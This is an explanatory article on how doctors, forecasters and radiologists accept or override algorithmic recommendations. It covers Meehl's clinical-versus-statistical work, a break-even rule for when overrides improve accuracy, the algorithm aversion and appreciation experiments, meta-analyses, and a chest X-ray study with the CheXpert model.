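# How Professionals Accept, Ignore and Override AI Recommendations in Medicine and Forecasting

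## What it means to accept, ignore or override an AI recommendation

Many professionals now make decisions with a computer's recommendation in front of them. A hospital doctor sees a warning about a drug dose, and a demand planner (the person who estimates how much of a product a company will sell) sees a sales forecast. The professional usually makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. Researchers have studied this arrangement since at least the 1950s, at first with simple statistical formulas and now with neural networks and language models. Throughout, they have mainly asked whether the freedom to disagree makes the decisions better or worse.

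In a common medical case, a doctor orders a drug through the hospital's computer and a dose alert appears. The patient has taken the drug before without harm, so the doctor places the order anyway and enters the reason "patient has already tolerated". *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of such alerts, lists this among the reasons expert reviewers accepted as sound.

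The American psychologist Paul Meehl described a forecasting case in a 1954 book, which Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes at length. A researcher named Melton asked fourteen university counsellors to forecast the first-year grades of 543 new students. A regression equation made the same forecasts from two numbers, the student's aptitude test score and high school rank. The counsellors had both numbers, several other test results and an interview of 45 minutes to an hour with each student. Eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins too small to be statistically significant. When counsellors knew the equation's forecast before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was of borderline significance. Access to the statistical table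 did help the weakest counsellors, who then forecast as well as the good ones.

The doctor and the counsellors had information that the computer lacked. This information gave the doctor a good reason to disagree with the computer, but it seems to have misled the counsellors.

### Four outcomes

A recommendation here is any output that a computer system gives to a professional who makes the final decision. It can be a diagnosis, a probability, an alert, a forecast or an order. Professionals accept a recommendation when they make the decision it points to, whether or not they would have made that decision anyway. They override it when they see it and decide differently, and ignore it when they decide without taking it into account.

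Ignored recommendations are hard to identify in records. If a doctor closes an alert without reading it and carries on, the hospital's log will record an override. If a radiologist never looks at the AI's output but happens to reach the same diagnosis, the case will look like acceptance.

If the professional does see the recommendation, four things can happen.

| | Professional accepts | Professional overrides |
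|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Accurate advice spoiled |
| **AI is wrong** | Error goes through | Error caught, and corrected if the professional's own answer is right |

People who follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine (the bottom left cell) show automation bias. People might reject correct advice (the top right cell) for several reasons, including algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as accurate.

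Laboratory researchers often use a finer classification, because they can ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experimental study of reliance on AI, describes four outcomes when a person's first answer conflicts with the advice and one of the two is right. The person can keep a right answer despite wrong advice (correct self-reliance), abandon a right answer for wrong advice (over-reliance), switch from a wrong answer to right advice (correct AI reliance), or keep a wrong answer despite right advice (incorrect self-reliance).

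Other researchers use different names for these outcomes, and their names do not always match. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, includes a table that classifies cases by the first answer, the advice and the final answer. When a person drops a wrong answer and takes correct advice, the table lists the labels "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance". It is safer to compare studies by the combinations of answers and advice they count than by their labels.

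### What override rates and agreement rates leave out

Hospitals and companies can easily count overrides, so the override rate is the number they most often have. By itself, it doesn't measure whether the overrides improved decisions. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and two doctors each override it 70 times, a rate of 7%. The first doctor overrides 60 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and finishes with 950 correct decisions. The second overrides 10 wrong answers and 60 right ones, and finishes with 850.

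Someone has to judge individual cases to tell the two doctors apart. In the drug alert studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, panels of physicians, pharmacists and nurses did this by checking the doctor's stated reason against the patient's chart and published guidelines. This method is limited because it starts from the doctor's own explanation, which can be reasonable even when the outcome is bad. A study of only overridden alerts also leaves half of the table empty, because it cannot count the wrong alerts that doctors obeyed. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) took a fuller approach in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. They judged whether each alert at a Seoul hospital was clinically appropriate and whether the physician's response was appropriate.

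Agreement with an AI's recommendation does not show that the person relied on it. A radiologist who reads 100 scans unaided might reach the AI's conclusion on 90 of them. She then sees the AI's output and switches to its conclusion on 4 of the other 10. Her final decisions match the AI's in 94 cases, but the AI can have changed at most 4 of them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's views of their own competence affect their use of AI advice, measures agreement and switching separately. Its "agreement fraction" is the share of all decisions that match the system's, 94% for this radiologist. Its "switch fraction" is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer, here 40%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* excludes cases of initial agreement from its reliance outcomes because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought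 the same.

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice. It is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. A planner who first expects to sell 100 units, sees a forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

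All of these measures require an answer before the professional sees the recommendation, and asking for one can affect the results. People may defend an answer they have already committed to. They may also change it on a second look without any advice, so a switch does not fully prove that the recommendation influenced them. A randomised comparison avoids both problems by showing the recommendation to some professionals and not others. The difference between the groups is the effect of showing it, but this does not reveal which individual decisions the recommendation changed.

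### The break-even rule

How good do overrides have to be before they help? For a task with two possible answers, the algebra is short.

Let p be the probability that the AI is right. The professional overrides a share h of the AI's wrong answers (the helpful overrides) and a share f of its right answers (the false ones). Correct decisions then come from two places:

- The AI is right and the professional leaves its answer alone. This happens in a share p(1 − f) of all cases.
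- The AI is wrong and the professional overrides it. With only two answers, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one, so this adds (1 − p)h.

The final accuracy is therefore

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h.

The AI alone would have scored p. Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)h − pf, which is positive only if

h/f > p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. The professional has to be that many times more likely to override a wrong answer than a right one.

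For the AI that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the required ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9. Suppose a professional overrides 40 of its 100 errors and 80 of its 900 correct answers. She rejects 40% of the wrong answers and only about 9% of the right ones, a ratio of 4.5. She gains 40 correct decisions but loses 80, which leaves 860, compared with 900 for the AI alone. If she overrides the same 40 errors and only 30 correct answers, the ratio rises to 12 and the total to 910.

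The same rule is simpler in counts. In a task with two possible answers, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the losing example, 40 of 120 overrides were right, and in the winning example, 40 of 70 were.

The required ratio climbs steeply as the AI improves.

| AI accuracy (p) | Required ratio h/f | AI errors per 1,000 cases | If the professional catches half the errors, the share of correct answers she can override before doing net harm |
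|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 200 | 12.5% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 100 | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 50 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10 | 0.5% |

At 99% accuracy, the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A professional who catches all 10 but also rejects 10 of the 990 correct answers is no more accurate than the AI alone. So a habit of overriding that improved results with an older system can worsen them with a more accurate one, even if the professional's skill has not changed. But h and f may also change, because a more accurate system's errors may be either harder to notice or more obvious.

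The rule compares the professional's score when using the AI with the AI's score alone. Comparing her aided score with her unaided score can lead to the opposite conclusion from the same data. Suppose the professional in the losing example, working unaided, would have got right 700 of the 900 cases that the AI gets right and 50 of the 100 that it gets wrong, for a total of 750. With the AI's advice, she keeps her first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. She switches to the AI's answer in 120 of the 200 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps her own in 40 of the 50 where only she is right. Her score rises to 860, which is well above her unaided score but still below the AI's 900.

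The standard laboratory scores would make her look competent. *Knowing About Knowing* uses two of them. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and their first answer was wrong, which she did in 120 of 200 cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a right first answer when the AI's advice is wrong, which she did in 40 of 50, or 80%. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an evaluation of ways to improve people's reliance on language models, divides the rate of relying on correct advice by the rate of relying on wrong advice. Her ratio would be 60% divided by 20%, or 3. None of these figures shows that she got 40 fewer cases right than the AI, because they all leave out the cases where she and the AI initially agreed, including the 50 they both got wrong. A study can therefore report that people rely on AI well even when they are less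 accurate with its help than the AI is alone.

### More than two answers

When there are several possible answers, a professional can rightly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one. A doctor may correctly rule out the pneumonia the AI suggested but diagnose heart failure when the cause is a blood clot in the lung. If only a share r of the overridden errors end in the right answer, accuracy becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)hr, and the required ratio rises to p/(1 − p) divided by r. The professional who overrode 40 errors and 30 correct answers scored 910 when all 40 corrections were right. If half of them led to another wrong answer, she would gain 20 correct answers, lose 30 and score 890, below the AI. Her ratio of 12 would be less than the required 18.

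Numerical forecasts are almost never exactly right, so the size of the error matters. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* notes that in its numerical estimation task, a person can gain by switching to a wrong answer from the model if it is less wrong than their own. Its other task uses questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where every incorrect option counts as equally wrong. The size of the error also matters when people override a forecast. Suppose a system forecasts sales of 100 units and the company sells 120. A planner who changes the forecast to 110 improves it, though she is still wrong. One who changes it to 150 moves it in the right direction but increases the error from 20 units to 30. Counting good and bad overrides can mislead in forecasting, since one large bad change can cancel many small good ones, so researchers compare the average error before and after the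 change.

### How studies score accuracy

Any claim that an override was right depends on a reference standard, the answer a study uses to score both the human and the AI, such as a biopsy result, an expert panel's verdict or the actual sales figure. If an expert panel makes the same mistake as the AI, the study will count a doctor's correct override as an error.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has a disease, researchers usually split accuracy into two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

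Many AI systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor cannot tell from a high AUC how many errors to expect at the cut-off the hospital has chosen.

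High sensitivity also does not mean that a flag is probably right. Meehl and Rosen (1955) made this point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that they observed their colleagues confusing the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes’ Rule for Clinicians*, works through the proofs that Meehl and Rosen only allude to. The base rate, the share of people who have the condition to begin with, links the two probabilities.

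If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 108 flags, about 8%, are correct, while 891 of the 892 patients it clears are healthy. A doctor who dismisses nine flags in ten may therefore be judging them well, and one should expect high override rates when an AI looks for something rare.

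The break-even rule is a version of this arithmetic. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the share of people whom a test classifies correctly as the base rate times the sensitivity, plus the remaining share times the specificity. The same formula gives the professional's final accuracy if we treat her as a test applied to the AI's answers. The AI's accuracy then replaces the base rate, the rate at which she accepts correct answers (1 − f) replaces the sensitivity, and the rate at which she stops wrong ones (h) replaces the specificity.

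### When one kind of error costs more

In the rare disease example, the AI classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly. A doctor who overrode every flag would classify 990 correctly but send home all 10 sick patients. The number of correct decisions is therefore the wrong measure when a missed disease does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test.

When some errors do more harm than others, the ratio h/f has to exceed p/(1 − p) multiplied by the harm from overriding a right answer and divided by the harm avoided by correcting a wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a sick patient is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. For a flagged patient, the threshold would be only 0.09 if both errors were equally harmful, because so few flags are right. But overriding a correct flag means missing a disease, so the threshold rises fiftyfold to about 4.5. For an unflagged patient,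 the odds that the AI is right are 891 to 1, but a wrong override causes only a false alarm, so the threshold falls from 891 to about 18.

So the doctor faces two thresholds with the same system and can't work out either from a single accuracy figure. Forecasters have a similar problem when unsold stock and empty shelves cost different amounts. A planner who always orders a little more than the forecast may make the forecast less accurate and still save the company money.

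### Meehl, the broken leg and the formula

Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, also called actuarial or mechanical, a formula or table turns them into a prediction. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strictly he applied his criteria. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinician's or more accurate. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness, and Meehl warned that many had defects.

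*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the earliest comparison of professional judgment with a mechanical tally, from 1928. The sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Two of the prison psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than this tally when they predicted success, with 85% and 80% correct against 76%, but much less accurate when they predicted failure, with 30% and 51% against 69%. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of cases undecided, probably the difficult ones, while the tally covered every man.

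One of the studies in Pollock's extracts suggests that a crude count can compete with a psychiatrist because skilled judges can see what matters in a case but can't weigh it up reliably. Judges in the study read interviews and rated particular features of each case. A simple index built from such ratings predicted the clients' later progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. When three of the same judges predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another.

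Grove later gathered every comparison he could find on human behaviour and health. The early summary he and Meehl gave in 1996 covered 136 studies. The mechanical method was clearly ahead in 64, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the clinician was clearly ahead in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap of about the size of 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and more experience made little or no difference to how they compared with it. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reported the full analysis and put the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10%.

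This is strong evidence about which method is more accurate when each works separately. It is much weaker evidence about overrides, because a clinician who predicts without seeing the formula's answer has nothing to override. In Pollock's extracts, the closest thing to a test of overrides is the result for Melton's counsellors, which was borderline. Practitioners often told Meehl that they used both methods and that the two complemented each other. Grove and Meehl called this a "compromise" that evades the practical question. A parole board, for example, must make one decision about each prisoner, so when its judgment differs from the formula's prediction, it has to choose which to follow.

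The psychologist Gordon Allport raised a more basic objection, which Meehl quotes in his book. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport argued, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because a frequency describes a group. Meehl thought clinicians still had to use frequencies, but he gave the best-known example of a case where a fact about the individual should override the formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, which is too rare an event for the formula to include. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict that he will stay at home, however well the formula has performed on other people.

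This override is so safe under the break-even rule because a person who departs from the formula only for broken legs will almost never reject a correct prediction. That keeps f close to zero, so h/f is very large even if broken legs account for few of the formula's errors. The result depends on the fact behind the override being rare, easy to verify and nearly decisive. The doctor's reason for overriding the dose alert comes close to meeting these conditions, since the earlier prescription is in the patient's record and a colleague can check it. The counsellors had an impression of every student from an interview, so they could find grounds to depart from the equation whenever they liked.

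## Experiments on whether people prefer algorithmic or human advice

Someone who overrides a formula only when they know a decisive fact it leaves out has to trust it the rest of the time. Psychologists have tested how readily people do this, mostly with students and paid online participants who make forecasts for small bonuses. Two well-known sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the other, people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

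### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from the same facts.

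In the experiment's practice stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned after each how far off the forecast was. Another group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for all of the next ten applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

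The model forecast more accurately than the participants in every experiment. In the business school task, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In a second task, ranking American states by number of departing air passengers, people's average error was almost twice the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better overall, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only the people who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing the model remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments that had a comparison group.

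People were more forgiving of themselves than of the model. In the first experiment, confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's performance. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own performance, but this difference was not statistically significant.

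Unrealistic expectations probably explain part of this. In the largest experiment, the control group expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, but it placed only 6. People who discovered this had good reason to think less of the model, but they were wrong to bet instead on human forecasters, who got about 2 exactly right. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. More than half of each group still chose the model, so "aversion" here means a lower rate of use.

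### Allowing small changes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested a remedy in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, published in a journal in 2018. They suspected that people disliked having no say when the model seemed wrong. The working-paper version describes four experiments. In the first, 288 people predicted high school students' scores on a maths test, again with the option of using a model. The researchers told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

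Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later experiment with 816 online participants, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. The share choosing the model was 47% when they could not adjust its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5 on average.

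This control made people more accurate on average because more of them used the model, although their changes often made its forecasts worse. In the fourth experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned some people to follow the model exactly and let others change its forecasts freely, and those who could make changes had larger errors. Allowing changes of any size could even cancel the benefit of getting people to use the model. In the air passenger task, 77% chose the model when they could replace up to 10 of its 20 forecasts with any number they liked, but this group was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing.

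These participants had the same facts as the model, so they had no extra information with which to correct it. A demand planner who knows about a sales promotion that the computer forecast does not account for may have good reason to make a large change. Limiting changes to a few percent would block that correction along with the bad ones.

The fourth experiment also suggests that having some control makes people more willing to give it up later. After the first round, participants learned how well they had done and chose a method for the second. Of those who had been free to make changes, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been required to follow it.

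### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether advice from an algorithm moves people more than the same advice from other people. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and then gave a final answer. Half read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm took a simple average of those guesses.

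The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to advice from the algorithm and 0.30 to advice from other people. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds and whose advice was 163, a weight of 0.45 means moving up 9 pounds and 0.30 means moving up 6. The researchers counted anyone who moved away from the advice as 0 and anyone who went past it as 1. An average of 0.45 can come from most people moving nearly halfway, or from some adopting the advice and others ignoring it.

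The label had a similar effect in two less factual tasks, where people predicted how songs would rank on the American pop chart and how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice labelled "algorithm" | Weight of advice labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting song rankings | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
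| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also described the dating experiment to 119 researchers and offered a prize for accurate predictions of its result. Most of the researchers were recruited through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making. On average, the researchers predicted the opposite of the actual result, that people would give the algorithm less weight.

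People who show appreciation in this sense can still give the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice came from the estimates of 314 people. A common rule is that one other person's guess should get about as much weight as your own, or 0.5, while an average of 314 guesses should get nearly all the weight. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which fell much further short of the weight it should have received.

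### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups repeated the photograph task and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice came from a public forecasting tournament, again with one of the two labels.

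The lay participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person, while the professionals gave little weight to advice under either label. Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice carried the human label, but the lay participants were more accurate when it carried the algorithm label. The researchers concluded that the professionals had hurt their accuracy by discounting good advice.

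This conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the quality of the advice varied between them. The advice put the chance of the Tesla event at 20%, and Tesla narrowly missed the target, so the advice had a Brier score of 0.08. It put the chance of the cyber sanctions at only 12%, but they came two days before the deadline, which resulted in a score of 1.55. Anyone who kept a higher estimate on that question was right to do so. The professionals also had little reason to move towards the algorithm's estimate, because they saw no record of its past accuracy and no explanation of the number. Because they discounted the advice under both labels, their behaviour looks more like reluctance to take advice than algorithm aversion.

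### How both findings can hold

Differences in what participants had seen explain most of the conflict between Logg's and Dietvorst's results. Logg's participants never learned whether the algorithm had been right. Dietvorst's control groups had not seen the model perform either, and they preferred it or were about evenly split. Participants who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it.

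People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is another person or themselves. Logg and colleagues reused the air passenger task, without any practice stage, and asked 403 people whose estimate should decide their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

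Even 66% is well above the 47% who chose an unchangeable model for the same task in Dietvorst's follow-up. Participants in the follow-up had to commit to the model for 20 forecasts instead of one, and the researchers had told them its average error. Perhaps telling people that an algorithm is imperfect is enough to put them off, even if they never see it fail.

The human adviser in Logg's experiments was an anonymous participant or a crowd of them, a weak alternative to an algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. These participants may have disliked computers or assumed that the doctor knew more. An experiment can separate these explanations only if the two advisers are equally good.

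Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of the research, reports another suggestion that people favour algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This may help explain preferences about advice on films or medical treatment, but it fits the two main sets of experiments poorly. Dietvorst's participants also made forecasts about strangers, and they still turned against the model.

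### What the pooled studies show

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) explains people's preferences mainly by the type of task. This meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues combines 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise, people favour humans.

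The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held and 0.50 in favour of humans elsewhere. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a news article about the work, reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

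The rule describes averages, and single studies often break it. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* estimates the range that would contain a new study's result 80% of the time. For tasks that meet both conditions, that range is −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could easily find a mild preference for humans. Logg's dating experiment may be an exception in the other direction, since judging a romantic match seems to require attention to the individual. Although the meta-analysis is more recent, the latest articles on the supplement's list are from 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use.

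*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025) pooled 440 results on consumers, from about 76,000 people, and found a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21). This preference shrank over two decades of experiments and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which suggests that artificial experiments have exaggerated the resistance. Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses, whereas the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. Neither meta-analysis's average reliably predicts how people will react to a particular system.

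A third meta-analysis, *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing aversion to algorithms and found a small average benefit of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The authors recommend further tests of two simple measures: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

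Greater use of an algorithm is a good result only if people were rejecting too much of its advice. Consider again the AI that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and suppose an intervention halves overrides of both its right and wrong answers. A professional who overrode 40 wrong answers and 80 right ones now overrides 20 and 40, so her score rises from 860 to 880. A more discerning colleague who overrode 40 wrong answers and 30 right ones now overrides 20 and 15, so her score falls from 910 to 905. Both changes would count as successes in a study that measured only acceptance.

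### From lay participants to professionals

Dietvorst's experiments used online workers and laboratory volunteers, most of whom were probably students, and the 2018 follow-up calls for research on professional forecasters. Zehnle and colleagues studied consumers. Qin and colleagues tested whether results differed between crowdsourced online samples and other samples, but they don't list a comparison of professionals with lay people among the factors they tested. The 70 national security workers are therefore an important but small exception.

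Many of the pooled results concern people affected by a decision. A patient who wants a human doctor's diagnosis may fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual about them, whereas a doctor reading the AI's output worries about whether it is right about this patient. A finding that people resist AI in medical diagnosis may therefore predict which clinic patients choose but be of little use for predicting what doctors do with a recommendation.

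Many studies also record what people think of AI without observing what they do with it. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so a professional who praises a system in a survey may still override it at work. Some attitudes can't be scored for accuracy. For example, no test can check a job applicant's view that a hiring algorithm is unfair the way a biopsy can check a diagnosis.

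Professionals rarely face the choice in Dietvorst's main experiments, where people decided in advance to rely entirely on the model or entirely on themselves. A radiologist normally sees the AI's output on each scan and can use as much of it as she likes. One group in the follow-up's first experiment worked in roughly this way. They saw the model's forecasts and were free to change them, and their answers differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average. People in the all-or-nothing group, who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, differed by about 19 percentiles and did worse overall. So even people who would refuse to hand a decision to an algorithm may be strongly influenced by its answer once they see it.

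Professionals also use the same system for months, so they have many more chances to see it fail than participants in a laboratory session. If Dietvorst's result carries over, they should use the system less after seeing it make errors, even when it remains more accurate than they are. But they may see only some of its errors. A demand planner learns the sales figures within weeks, while a doctor who sends a patient home may never find out that the diagnosis was wrong. Experiments can test whether the source of advice matters to doctors or planners by showing them the same advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. To establish whether their preference does any harm, a study must also score their decisions.

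## Experiments with radiologists shown AI predictions

Radiology suits this kind of test because experimenters can show radiologists old cases with or without an AI's output and score every answer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed such experiment. The paper first appeared in 2023 and was revised in August 2026.

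### The chest X-ray experiment

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed cases drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on staff at a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before.

The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray, but the history can change which diagnosis is most likely. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, while without a cough cancer becomes more likely.

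The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of 14 common findings. Before starting, the participants read about its accuracy and looked at its output for 50 example patients. During the experiment, they used a slider to give their own probability for each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal-looking heart or centre of the chest).

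Radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to hire, so the researchers wanted to compare each radiologist's own readings with and without AI predictions. However, a radiologist who has already read a case may remember her answer or the AI's. The researchers used three designs with different weaknesses.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
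| 1 | 159 | Read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions | No radiologist reads the same case with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | She may remember earlier sessions |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 cases without AI, then again with it | A second look might change the answer by itself |

Memory of earlier sessions does not seem to have been a serious problem. In the second design, radiologists' assessments moved towards an AI prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

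Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, set the reference standard by reading all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. The researchers did not use later test results because many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

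### A more accurate AI that did not help on average

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's unaided answer with CheXpert's prediction would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained useful information that CheXpert's predictions lacked.

The AI's rank depends on the standard used to score it. When Agarwal and colleagues scored everyone against the average answers of the other participants, the AI fell to between the 43rd and 48th percentile. When they kept the original panel but dropped the cases on which its average was too close to 50% to give a clear answer, the AI was at the 61st percentile. The claim that the AI outperformed most radiologists is therefore less secure than the results on how radiologists used it, which changed little under most of the other standards.

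When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own probabilities moved closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%. But their answers came no closer to the panel's. Without AI or clinical history, their average error was 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1, and showing them the AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, well within chance. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average improvement of more than about 3%. Clinical history reduced the error by 4.0%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

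Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The researchers also grouped the cases by what the radiologist had thought without AI. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy when the radiologist had been unsure and reduced it when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

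The second comparison is harder to interpret. Radiologists' answers vary a little between readings, so someone who gives a very low probability the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, even without AI. Since most findings are absent, the higher probability is usually less accurate, which would make the AI appear to harm confident radiologists. Grouping by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction does not depend on the radiologist's answers.

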